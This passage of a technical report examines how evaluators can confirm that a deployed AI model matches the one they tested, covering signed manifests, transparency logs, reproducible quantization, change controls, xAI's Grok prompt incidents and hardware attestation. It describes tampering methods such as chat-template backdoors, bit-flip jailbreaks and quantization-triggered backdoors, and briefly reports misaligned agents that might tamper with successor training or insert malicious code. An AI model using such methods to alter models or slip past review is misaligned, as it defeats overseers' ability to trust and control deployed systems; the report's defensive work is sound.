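| Root keys, which approve all of Sigstore's other keys | People in several organisations, who keep the keys offline | With enough of them, such as three out of five, take over every Sigstore service |

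A publisher can sign one file in March and a different file in June under the same model name, and both signatures will be valid, so the publisher's signature alone does not show that a file is the one that was tested. The evaluator should keep a manifest of the tested files' hashes and sign it with a key that the publisher does not hold. The publisher then cannot substitute another hash later and claim that it belonged to the tested model.

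Computing a hash requires access to the weight file. An evaluator with only network access, as METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, has to accept a hash from the developer and trust that it came from the file that produced the answers. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so an evaluator who tested an earlier checkpoint would have to ask for a separate hash of that checkpoint.

### What a public log adds

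If an evaluator logs the hash of the tested weights in March, nobody can quietly replace it with a different value in June. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, so a company could log one for every closed model it submits for testing. An auditor who later gained access to the company's servers could then compare the logged hash with the hash of the file in use.

Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) explains how tampering with such a log can be detected. The log is a Merkle tree, so altering an old entry changes the root, and outside parties called witnesses can detect the change. In an ordinary database, the owner or an intruder could edit an old hash without anyone noticing.

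The log does not check whether a signed model is malicious, so a thief who takes over a publisher's account can sign a malicious model and add it to the log. The log helps when the publisher notices an entry it did not expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who tries to release a model as if the company had signed it. Trail of Bits warns that a log offers much less security if nobody monitors it.

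Google, which helped develop the signing software, goes further and claims that a public log makes "split-view" attacks impossible, so every user gets exactly the same model. In a split-view attack, different users see different versions of what should be one record. Sigstore is more cautious and considers an attacker who controls both a log and all of its monitors, and who could therefore show different records to different users without being detected. Even a log that works correctly will accept two different files from the same publisher. To confirm that a model is the tested one, a user has to look for the hash that the evaluator recorded, because a valid entry under the right company name could be for a different file.

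### What matching hashes leave open

A match shows that two files contain the same bytes, but not that the original file was sound. Sigstore states that a signature does not guarantee that the signed file is "good", or even that the signer should have signed it. Google's assurance likewise holds only if nobody compromised the systems that trained the model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) points out that integrity checks also cannot rule out a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a rare input sets off.

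This limitation matters less for an old evaluation than for security in general. If the served file has a backdoor and its hash matches the tested file's, the tested file had the backdoor too. The evaluator may have missed it, but that would be a flaw in the original test, and the time since then has not made the result less reliable.

A larger problem is that a signed model file usually contains nothing that links it to an evaluation. Tan and colleagues propose signed statements about a model, each including a summary of the model's evaluations and the hash of the exact file the statement describes. Before an organisation deploys the model, a program would check these statements and admit, quarantine or block the file. Anyone reading a refusal rate could then tell which file it applied to. The proposal is a short position paper with a plan for testing the system but no results yet. Google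 also hopes to include evaluation results in signed records.

A manifest can cover tokenizer and settings files as well as the weights. It leaves out system prompts and filters unless the provider stores these as files and lists them too. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, cite attacks that place a backdoor in the chat template, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message. These attacks don't change the weights, so a check of the weights alone would not detect them.

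### Between the check and the running model

Someone could replace the file after the check and before the server reads it. A start-up script might point to a different file. The serving software might reduce the precision of the weights as it loads them, so the numbers in memory differ from those in the file.

Google recommends checking a model each time someone uploads it to a distribution site, selects it for an application, or uses it as the starting point for another training run. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a tool that checks signed models inside a cluster, a group of servers that one system manages. Both approaches shorten the time between checking a model and using it.

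The serving software can do better by reading the file into memory once, hashing that copy and loading the model from it. Nobody can then swap the file between hashing and loading. The OMS software can support this because, as Red Hat notes, it can hash data in memory as well as files. Any conversion would still have to happen after hashing, so the provider would need to record which conversion the software applies.

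Once the model is running, its weights in memory can change without changing the file on disk or its hash. A hardware fault can flip a bit, and an attacker may be able to flip chosen ones. Liu and Tsai cite *PrisonBreak* (2024), which reports jailbreaking language models (getting them to ignore their safety training) with at most 25 targeted bit flips.

A provider can reload the checked file at regular intervals, which removes any corruption in memory. But this does not show whether the weights were intact when the server answered earlier requests. Periodically hashing the weights in memory would give some evidence about that period, though only for the moments when the hashes were taken. This is also harder than hashing a file, because the software may have rearranged the weights or split them across several chips, and the provider would need a reference hash for each arrangement.

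A hash check at every startup detects accidental changes to the weights if the approved hash is correct. Tampering is harder to rule out because an intruder who can replace the weights may also be able to replace the program that checks them. NVIDIA advises users to verify the signing software itself when they install it.

A dishonest provider can run the check on the right file and serve a different one, unless hardware outside its control enforces the check at run time.

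### Why quantization breaks the chain

Many people who run models on their own computers use a quantized copy instead of the file the developer signed. A common format for these copies is GGUF, which can be read by llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models. The person who makes the copy often has no connection with the developer.

The signed hash does not help someone who has only the quantized copy. Quantization rewrites the weights, so the hash changes whether the work was honest, careless or malicious. A hash also does not measure how much the model's behaviour changes. To show that a quantized file came from the signed weights, somebody has to repeat the quantization and obtain the same file.

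Software developers already do this with ordinary programs. Independent rebuilders compile a program from its published source code and check whether the result is identical to the distributed version. Liu and Tsai report that more than 96% of packages in one release of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, pass such a test. They describe the equivalent process for a model as

*Q* = *T*(*W*, *θ*, *C*, *M*; *E*).

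Here *Q* is the quantized file, *T* is the quantization procedure, and *W* is the full-precision weights. *θ* is the recipe that sets the precision of each part, *C* is calibration data about which weights matter most, and *M* is other contents such as the tokenizer. *E* is the build environment, including the version of the quantizing program, the compiler that built it and the processor type. If a publisher records all of these, an outsider can in principle recompute *Q* and compare hashes.

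In August 2026 the researchers took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and excluded two that contained no GGUF weight file. None of the remaining 198 recorded enough for someone to rebuild its file bit for bit. The source weights and calibration data were available for 148 repositories under a generous rule and 111 under a stricter one, but every repository lacked a record of the build environment. Nineteen gave the version of llama.cpp in their written descriptions, but none named the compiler, the processor type or an important arithmetic setting.

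The result of 0 out of 198 is partly due to GGUF having no standard field for the build environment. A determined person can still rebuild some of the files by trying likely environments until the hashes match. This worked for three files in the survey, and nobody has measured how many of the others could be rebuilt this way.

### Rebuilding eight files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories, all from one publisher who discloses more than most. Each repository offered one version at roughly four bits per weight and another at eight, which gave eight target files. They compared hashes of the weight data only, leaving out the header, where the quantizing program may write details such as local file paths.

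| Target files | Rebuilt from the published description alone | Rebuilt with two missing details, x86 processor | Rebuilt with two missing details, arm64 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit versions | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Eight-bit versions | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Total | 1 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

One missing detail was the precision of each part of the model. A label such as "Q4_K_M" suggests about four bits per weight throughout, but the publisher had kept some parts of the newer models at higher precision and the description did not mention this. The researchers could get the precision of each part from the finished file, which lists it.

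The other detail was a compiler setting that controls how a processor calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. Some processors can do this in one operation and round once. Others multiply, round, add and round again. Suppose a computer keeps only two significant digits, and *a* = *b* = 1.1 and *c* = −1.2. The product is 1.21. If the computer rounds it to 1.2 before adding *c*, the answer is 0. If it rounds only at the end, the answer is 0.01.

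Real processors keep many more digits, but a tiny rounding difference can still affect a quantized file. The quantizer divides the weights into blocks and searches for the scale that gives each block the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, rounding can decide between them, and a new scale can change the stored codes for the whole block. Honest people can therefore produce different files from the same weights and recipe if they use different kinds of computer.

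In a separate experiment, turning off the single-rounding operation made the outputs identical on both kinds of computer for all four quantization types. The researchers checked quality in only one model, where the average error in predicting text changed by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. A proposal to turn the operation off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

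The setting does not solve every case. The file that failed on both processors came from an older version of llama.cpp, which tailored the quantizing code to the machine that compiled it. The researchers tried six build set-ups, and the best reproduced 170 of the 339 tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the model. The two additional failures on arm64 were much less serious. In each, the two processors encoded blocks of zeros differently in a single tensor, which changed the hash but not the numbers.

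The calibration values were also hard to reproduce. For one model, the researchers downloaded the text that the publisher had used and recomputed the values. None of the 186 entries matched exactly, although the typical difference was about 5 parts in 100,000. When they quantized the model with their own values, 141 of its 335 tensors changed. A publisher who wants others to be able to rebuild a file therefore has to share the exact calibration file and record its hash.

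These trials covered a few models, one quantizing program and mostly one publisher's work. They show that rebuilding is possible when the records are good, but the 7-out-of-8 result can't be generalized to all GGUF files. It also doesn't apply to closed services, where outsiders have neither the source weights nor the quantized file.

### What a quantizer's signature shows

The person who quantizes a model could sign the resulting file. The signature would show who published the file and that nobody had altered it since, but not that it is a faithful copy of the developer's model. A quantizer could insert a backdoor before signing, and the signature would still be valid.

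Liu and Tsai propose that the quantizer instead sign a manifest that lists, among other things, the hash of the source weights, the recipe, the calibration data and the build environment. Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and publish their results in an append-only log, which users could read without rebuilding anything themselves. If the listed environment always produces the same file, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose an alteration.

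Rebuilding cannot expose a problem that was already in the source. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes an attack in which someone prepares full-precision weights that misbehave only after quantization. An evaluator could test the original model and find nothing wrong, then an honest quantizer would produce the harmful version and every rebuilder would get the same file. Liu and Tsai tried the published attack code on a small model and did not get it to work, but this was a preliminary run and is weak evidence about other models. An evaluator can avoid the problem by testing the quantized file that people will run and recording its hash.

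When a rebuild does not match exactly, a verifier might check whether the differences look like ordinary rounding. In the researchers' tests, statistical checks of this kind caught random edits once there were enough of them, but missed some small, deliberate ones, including an edit that changed the model's answer to a simple prompt. An unusual pattern is therefore a good reason to investigate, but the quantizer may have been dishonest even if the differences look ordinary.

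### Checking only part of a file

It may seem cheaper to check a random sample of a file's blocks than all of them. Whether this works depends on how many blocks have changed. Suppose a file has *N* blocks, *m* of them altered, and a checker examines *k* different blocks at random. The checker finds at least one altered block with probability

*P* = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. When *m* is small compared with *N*, this is close to 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*m*. Setting *P* to 0.95 gives

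*k* ≈ *N*(1 − 0.05^(1/*m*)).

For a file of one million blocks, the results are:

| Altered blocks | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 100 | about 29,500 |
| 25 | about 113,000 |
| 1 | 950,000 |

Checking a small sample of blocks would probably catch most routine updates and accidents, because further training usually changes weights throughout a model and loading the wrong checkpoint replaces nearly every block. Deliberate tampering can change far fewer blocks. If an attacker changed one bit in each of 25 blocks, someone who checked 3,000 blocks would have only about a 7% chance of finding any of the changes.

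Hashing the whole file has no such gap, because changing any bit changes the hash. It is also fast. PyPI's *A tool for signing and verifying ML models* lists timings for an early version of the signing software, which verified a 14-gigabyte model in 1.8 seconds on a machine with 48 virtual processors and in about two minutes on one with two. These timings come from a single run, and a slow disk would add to them. At the faster rate, a one-terabyte file would take a little over two minutes.

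Liu and Tsai recommend rebuilding the entire file, rather than a random sample of blocks, whenever an exact rebuild is possible. Sampling saves more work when a verifier has to rebuild each block, because quantizing takes more work than hashing. In their example, a model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks. If someone had altered 100 of them, a verifier would need about 810,000 random checks for a 95% chance of detection. Each check would need its own proof that the block belongs to the file, and these proofs could add up to about 0.65 gigabytes. The verifier must also confirm that the source weights are the signed ones. If the developer published only a single hash of the source file, this means downloading all 14 gigabytes even to check a sample.

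## Controlling and recording who can change the model

Anyone who can replace both the weight file and the program that checks its hash can defeat the check. Access controls limit which people and programs have that power, and change logs record what they do with it. Neither requires anyone to watch the model continuously. Suppose only five people could have changed a system between March and June, and a trustworthy log shows that none of them did. An evaluator then has good reason to rely on the March results, even though nobody outside the company saw the system in between.

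### Permissions, approvals and logs

The table relates six common controls to the four sources of change: routine updates, accidents, tampering by an insider or intruder, and deliberate substitution by the provider.

| Control | How it works | Source of change it addresses | Whose honesty it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write permissions | Only listed accounts can change a file or setting | Accidents and tampering by everyone else | Everyone on the list, and the administrators who maintain it |
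| Approval by two people | A change takes effect only after a second person accepts it | An accident or tampering by one person | At least one of the two |
| Separate training and release staff | Those who train can't put a model into service, and those who release can't edit one | Tampering by one team, or accidental release of an unfinished checkpoint | At least one team, and the managers who assign the roles |
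| Signed release pipeline | Software releases only files with the required signatures and test records | Accidental release of the wrong file, or a swap on the way to the servers | Whoever writes the pipeline's rules and holds its keys |
| Write-once storage | The system accepts new files but refuses to overwrite or delete old ones | Tampering with saved checkpoints or logs | Whoever operates the storage |
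| Log kept by another party | Each change sends an entry to an outside organisation | Exposes tampering and unannounced routine updates | The outside organisation, and the provider for sending every entry |

None of these controls stops a provider that decides to substitute another model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy study of secret modifications to AI systems, warns that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

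Permissions have to cover the whole configuration. If a company let three engineers replace the weights but three hundred edit the system prompt, a list of the people who can replace the weights would be little help in working out who could have changed a refusal rate.

Approval by two people fails if the second person accepts changes without reading them, or if an intruder steals both logins. It is also weaker if the person making a change chooses the reviewer. Suppose 50 people can approve changes and 3 of them are working together. If one of the 3 makes a change and can choose the reviewer, they will pick a partner. If software picks at random from the other 49 people, the chance of getting a partner is 2/49, or about 4%, and otherwise an honest colleague reviews the change.

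Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each deployment and that someone independent verify that the deployed model matches the authorised checkpoint. They also recommend logging who approved the release, what testing took place and how the model should behave. An evaluator with access to this log could connect a test to a release, which outsiders currently can't do from companies' public documents.

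A signed pipeline can enforce part of this automatically. In the scheme that Tan and colleagues propose, a program checks a model's signed statements before deployment and records each of its decisions. For example, if a downloaded checkpoint had no signature and came in a format that can run hidden code when a server loads it, the program would quarantine the file and list the missing evidence, and a person would decide what to do. The scheme assumes that the organisation running the program enforces its rules and keeps its logs, so an outsider still has to trust that organisation.

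Write-once storage is useful mainly because it preserves a copy to compare with later. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for training data, and it suits checkpoints equally well. They also discuss saving a snapshot at every training step, but expect this to need too much storage. If the weights take up one terabyte, 100,000 snapshots would fill 100 petabytes. To check whether a March result still applies, someone only needs to save the checkpoint that the evaluator tested and each version that the provider later released, and compare these copies with the file in use.

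A log that shows no changes is evidence that nobody changed the model only if nobody can delete entries and every way of changing the model produces one. An outside log-keeper can prevent the provider from deleting entries. Numbering the entries makes deletions detectable, and if the logger makes a routine entry every few minutes, a gap reveals that someone has switched it off. Ensuring that every change is logged is harder, because engineers may overlook one way of making changes or create a new one. An auditor can ask the provider to make a harmless change in each known way and check that an entry appears, but this won't reveal ways that nobody has thought of.

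People with no permissions can also influence the weights if the provider keeps training on their data. Banerjee and Aarne describe attackers who coax bad answers out of a chatbot and reward them with thumbs-up ratings. The log would show only an authorised training run, but that is enough to show that the weights have changed and that an old evaluation result needs new support.

### Protection against theft and against alteration

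SecurityWeek notes that an attacker may alter a model's weights without stealing them, or copy them and leave the original file unchanged. Only alteration puts the earlier test results in doubt.

Copying a model and altering it require different defences. Large models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. An alarm for large outgoing transfers would miss someone who changed a few numbers in the file or one line of a system prompt, because those changes don't require a large outgoing transfer. Read-only access prevents alteration but still allows copying. Encryption makes a stolen disk useless without the key, but anyone who holds the key can encrypt altered weights and replace the originals with them.

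The best-known standard for protecting model weights concerns theft. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for AI companies in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The study covers only theft, copying and mimicry of weights. It acknowledges that a model's integrity, meaning its freedom from unauthorised changes, is also important, but leaves it out. Limiting access makes both theft and alteration harder, so a company at a high level probably protects its weights better against both. However, RAND did not design the levels to measure protection against alteration, so an evaluator shouldn't use them for that purpose.

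A later guide, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, addresses weights that someone has "stolen or altered" and recommends encryption, access controls and version monitoring. However, its detailed advice is mostly about theft. It links all six of its listed controls for the weights of deployed models to model theft. Three of the explanations also mention manipulation or tampering, but none of the six controls checks which version is running.

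Companies' own standards also give little space to integrity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical assets as goals. For unreleased weights, it lists encryption, continuous monitoring, approval by several people and detailed logging. These are the right kinds of control, but OpenAI does not specify there whether the approval rule covers replacing weights as well as reading them. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists insiders among the threats its security must address. It describes encryption, role-based access and real-time monitoring of weights as measures "to prevent unauthorized transfer", meaning theft. Its security section mentions integrity only for personal data and users' content.

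Banerjee and Aarne conclude that no framework covers integrity the way RAND's levels cover theft, and they want the US standards institute, NIST, to write voluntary guidance. They worry most about poisoned training data and about an attacker who trains a harmful model separately and swaps it in. They consider direct edits to the weights a lower priority because such damage is easy to detect. Setting many weights to zero leaves an obvious pattern, and adding random noise makes the model predict text noticeably worse than its saved checkpoints. This argument is convincing for crude damage, but a small, targeted edit, such as the 25 bit flips mentioned earlier, might not noticeably worsen the model's predictions, so a company would still need to compare hashes.

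### Three changes to Grok's instructions

At least three times in 2025, xAI lost control of the instructions it gave Grok. In February, users of the social network X noticed that Grok had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that the instruction briefly affected Grok's answers. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI said it had removed the instruction, and Euronews (2025) corroborated this by checking Grok's answers.

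The second change took effect at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and other unrelated subjects. Newsday (2025) reported that the replies appeared to have stopped spreading by Thursday, so the change probably lasted less than two days. xAI said that an employee had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised modification. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. The Decoder reported that xAI also restored the earlier prompt and promised a 24-hour monitoring team.

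In July, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. This time xAI blamed an accident. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes its explanation that an update to other software had added outdated instructions to those Grok received. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. xAI switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m. the next day, just over 16 hours later, according to a copy of its statement on the web page *groks instructies*. xAI deleted the added text, tested the bot on the posts that had triggered the problem, and said it had introduced further monitoring and pre-release procedures.

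xAI said that the July fault was independent of the underlying language model, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. It also said that it normally tests a new model first alone and then together with the bot's system prompt and tools. Those tests covered the instructions that xAI meant to use, and the update then added others. A rule that a colleague must review edits to the prompt doesn't necessarily cover code that adds text to it. The provider needs to record the complete instructions that reach the model, after every program has made its additions, and compare them with the approved version.

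Publishing the prompts did not fill this gap. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that one of the lines xAI blamed in July was missing from the history of its published prompts. xAI was updating that collection by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish each new prompt automatically when it went into use. However, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reported in November that xAI regularly published its prompts, while Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed none for their leading systems.

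xAI provided the account of who made the February and May changes and why. A log kept by another party could have confirmed it. xAI's 2026 framework lists system prompts among the company's safeguards against misuse, but the security section does not mention approval for changes to them.

### AI agents with write access

The same controls have to apply to AI agents, because companies increasingly let models write and run the software that trains and releases other models. Banerjee and Aarne cite Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and said that AI wrote all the code he contributed in December 2025. One engineer's report doesn't show how much of a company's release work agents do, or whether they have permission to deploy the code they write. But an agent that writes release software can affect which model is released even if a person triggers the release.

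Banerjee and Aarne list four groups that might attack a model's integrity. One is misaligned agents, which pursue goals their developers did not intend and might tamper with the training of their successors. They thought that current models probably could not do this yet but might be able to soon. The AISI tests described earlier are a reason for more caution, because models in those tests tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, although the institute had switched off some safeguards.

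An agent needs its own account. If it uses an engineer's login, the log will show its changes as the engineer's, and the agent will have every permission the engineer has. A company can allow an agent to propose a change but not to approve it, release it or edit the log. The log should also record which model version the agent ran on and who gave it the task. If investigators later find a fault in that version, they can look up every change made by agents running on it.

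A second agent is a poor substitute for a second person, because two copies of one model are likely to have the same blind spots and would share any hidden flaw. Human reviewers have limits too. OpenAI's framework describes a capability level at which a model can insert subtle flaws "that survive expert review" and exploit gaps in monitoring, though OpenAI calls its levels for this kind of risk exploratory. If a model reached that level, human approval of its code would be much weaker evidence that the code was safe. Agents can also produce changes faster than people can read them, so a company that wants meaningful approvals may have to limit how many changes an agent can submit.

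### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

Nuclear inspectors have long had to deal with periods when they can't watch the material they have measured. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measure the material, put seals on containers and leave cameras running. A seal shows on the next visit whether someone has opened the container, though it doesn't keep anyone out. If the seals are intact and the recordings are complete, the inspectors have what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, and they can rely on the earlier measurement. If a seal is broken or a camera has failed, they generally have to measure the material again.

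An evaluator can treat a provider's records in the same way. A complete log supports the earlier test, and a gap in the log is a reason to check the model again, even if nothing suggests that someone changed it. The IAEA has the advantage of controlling its own seals and cameras, whereas an AI provider usually runs both the model and the logs. Having another party keep the log would be closer to the IAEA's arrangement.

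An evaluator can rely less on a seal for a weight file than for a container of uranium, because the file can be copied. Removing uranium leaves less in the container, but someone can copy a weight file without changing the original, alter the copy and serve that instead. The seal on the tested file would still be intact, even though users would be getting answers from a different file.

An evaluator can recheck model weights more easily than an inspector can recheck nuclear material. Measuring nuclear material again takes time and leaves some uncertainty, and spent fuel in a heavy storage cask is very hard to reach. Hashing a weight file takes minutes, and the hash either matches or it doesn't. After a gap in the log, an evaluator with a trusted hash from the day of the test and access to the file that the servers load can check almost at once whether the weights are the ones tested, but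 still won't know which weights answered users during the gap. If nobody recorded a filter or routing rule at the time of the test, the evaluator has nothing to compare it with and has to run the relevant tests again.

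## Proving which model is running with trusted hardware and cryptographic proofs

A dishonest provider could still pass a hash check with one file and serve another. To rule that out, an outsider needs evidence that comes from the running system and that the provider can't forge. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of what it has loaded. A cryptographic proof of inference shows mathematically that a particular set of weights produced a particular answer. Attestation can now add as little as a few percent to the cost of running a large model, but it requires trust in the chip maker. Proofs don't require that trust, but producing one can take about 50 times as long as producing the answer.

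### How remote attestation works

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor designed to shield a program from the machine's owner. It encrypts the program's memory and can attest to what runs inside. An outside verifier uses it as follows:

1. When the enclave starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and the software image it loads. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
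2. The program in the enclave generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private key in protected memory.
3. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements and the new public key. It signs with a secret key inside the chip, which nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
4. The verifier checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. They then compare the measurements with expected values, which they can compute themselves if the software is public.
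5. If everything matches, the verifier encrypts a request so that only the measured program can read it.

The hardware typically chains the measurements together. If *x*₁, *x*₂, … are the components in the order they load, then, in the same notation as for a Merkle tree,

*m*ᵢ = *H*( *m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *H*(*x*ᵢ) ).

A program that loads later can add to this chain but can't restore an earlier value, so malicious software can't erase the record of its own loading.

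The public key in the report prevents a provider from showing a genuine report from an enclave while answering requests from an ordinary server. The verifier should also send a fresh random number for the hardware to include in the report, so that the provider can't reuse an old one.

A valid report shows that the expected program started, but not which weights it loaded afterwards, unless the program is designed to check them.

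### From the audit to the user's answer

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a system that links an evaluation to the answers users later receive. They assume that the provider won't show its weights to the auditor and that the auditor won't show its questions to the provider. The system has four stages:

1. **Preparation.** The provider sends its encrypted model to an enclave. The enclave quantizes the model, hashes the original and the quantized version, and publishes a signed statement that one came from the other. This stage is optional.
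2. **Audit.** The provider sends the quantized model to a new enclave, and the auditor sends the test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and releases only an overall score.
3. **Publication.** A signed statement links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the score. The enclave publishes it in a public log.
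4. **Use.** Another enclave downloads the published statements and includes them in its own attestation. It hashes the model that the provider loads and shuts down if the hash doesn't match. Otherwise, each user gets an answer with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

With this last statement, a user no longer has to rely on the model's name. If the provider tried to load other weights, the enclave would shut down before answering. The same check also detects when an engineer deploys the wrong version by mistake.

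The published pseudocode leaves the score out of the data that the hardware signs after the audit, although the paper's text describes the score as part of the signed statement. A working system has to include the score in the signed data, because otherwise someone could attach a different score to a valid statement.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so they had to run the model on CPUs instead of a GPU. They used Llama-3.1-8B, quantized to four bits, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions, summarization tasks, and conversations that might elicit toxic answers. They also ran the tests on three setups without an enclave.

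| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Multiple-choice accuracy | Toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, 4-bit model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% | 2.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, 4-bit model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% | 2.0% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, 4-bit model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% | 1.7% |
| No enclave, GPU, 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% | 2.6% |

By these figures, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. The paper's introduction gives a ratio of 21.7, but that matches the four-core run without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). Most of the extra cost came from using CPUs instead of a GPU. On four cores, the enclave reduced speed by only about 10%, but it needed a larger machine, so the run cost 2.2 times as much as the equivalent run without an enclave.

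### Testing a quantized stand-in

The design lets a provider serve the full model after an auditor has tested only the quantized version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the audit would then be a valid approximation. The attestation shows that the quantized model came from the full one, but only a comparison of their behaviour can show whether the two behave alike.

Their own data don't settle this. Multiple-choice accuracy was 7.5 percentage points higher on the GPU, but that run also used a different context size, so precision may not explain the whole gap. In a separate experiment, they compared two-, four- and eight-bit versions of the model and found 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers in 500. Although these counts are similar, there were too few prompts to show that the versions are equivalent within a margin of half a percentage point, because 12 in 500 is compatible with a true rate anywhere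 from about 1.4% to 4.1%.

The simplest solution is to serve the version the auditor tested. On current hardware, a provider can often do this without shrinking the model.

### Including the weights in the attestation

A basic attestation doesn't cover a model's weights, because the server usually reads them from a disk after the hardware has measured the start-up software. In February 2026, Tinfoil, a company that hosts AI models in enclaves, described a tool called Modelwrap that makes the attestation cover the weights too (Tinfoil, 2026).

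Modelwrap downloads a fixed version of a model and packs its files into a read-only disk image. It divides the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a Merkle tree from their hashes. Tinfoil adds the root of the tree to the operating system's start-up settings, which the hardware measures. When the server reads the weights, a part of Linux called dm-verity checks every block against the root. If a block doesn't match, the server gets a read error instead of the data.

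The hardware's report therefore covers weights the machine has not yet loaded. Tinfoil designed this to close the gap between checking a file and loading it, even if an attacker controls the host machine.

For a public model, anyone can run Modelwrap on the same files and compare the root with the one in the report. Users of a private model can't inspect its weights, but they can confirm that the root stays the same. An evaluator who recorded the root during a test could therefore check months later whether the same weights are running.

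According to Tinfoil, the tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the disk image. Packing the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2 model took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. On a fast disk, the checks made loading take about 80% longer, but they didn't slow answers afterwards because they apply only to reads from the disk. Once the weights are in memory, their integrity depends on the hardware. These are the vendor's own figures, but the tool is open source, so others can repeat the measurements.

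### The cost on current GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version of their system on suitable GPUs might reduce the overhead to about five times. They also noted that GPU enclaves did not yet support models spread over several GPUs. Both assessments of the hardware are now out of date.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the performance of a machine that had eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor, with its protections on and off. In protected mode, the processor and the GPUs each produce an attestation, and the hardware encrypts the data that passes between them.

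| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|
| Model on one GPU, with well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Model with 229 billion parameters on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Some standard or poorly configured serving software | 30–40% |

The large slowdowns come mainly from communication with the GPU, as encryption barely affects its calculations. Sending the GPU one command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. A server may send well over a hundred commands for each step of an answer. In a simulated step with about 181 commands, protection made the work 2.41 times slower when the program sent them one by one, but only 4% slower when it recorded the whole sequence and sent it at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier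 study of the older H100 GPU, which also found that data transfer between the processor and GPU was an important source of overhead.

Model size is a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2025. Asad and Grunseid's tests included a model with 397 billion parameters. Each GPU had about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight GPUs provide nearly 1.5 terabytes for the weights and working data. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure models spread over several machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently.

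Both researchers work at Confidential.ai. They measured only speed during normal running, excluding attestation and start-up time, and assumed the hardware was secure. They cite a similarly low overhead reported by NVIDIA, which also has a commercial interest in a good result, so an independent test would still be useful.

Slow hardware is therefore no longer a strong reason for providers not to offer attestation, although Ristea and Mavroudis point out that providers would still need considerable engineering work and systems to manage the keys. None of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied gave customers a way to check which model it was serving. Tinfoil claims not to have seen another hosting company offer a guarantee as strong as its own. An outsider can't add attestation to a service without the provider's help.

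### What hardware attestation leaves to trust

Accepting an attestation means trusting the manufacturer to have designed the chip well and to protect the keys that authenticate it. In the Nitro prototype, that meant trusting Amazon, which supplied both the secure hardware and the cloud service. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust.

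Requiring matching attestations from several makers' enclaves makes a result harder to forge but makes leaks more likely. Suppose each of three makers' enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken. An attacker must break all three to forge the result, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125%. But breaking any one is enough to steal the weights or the test questions, and the chance that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A provider with valuable weights may therefore refuse to use several makers, even if auditors would prefer it.

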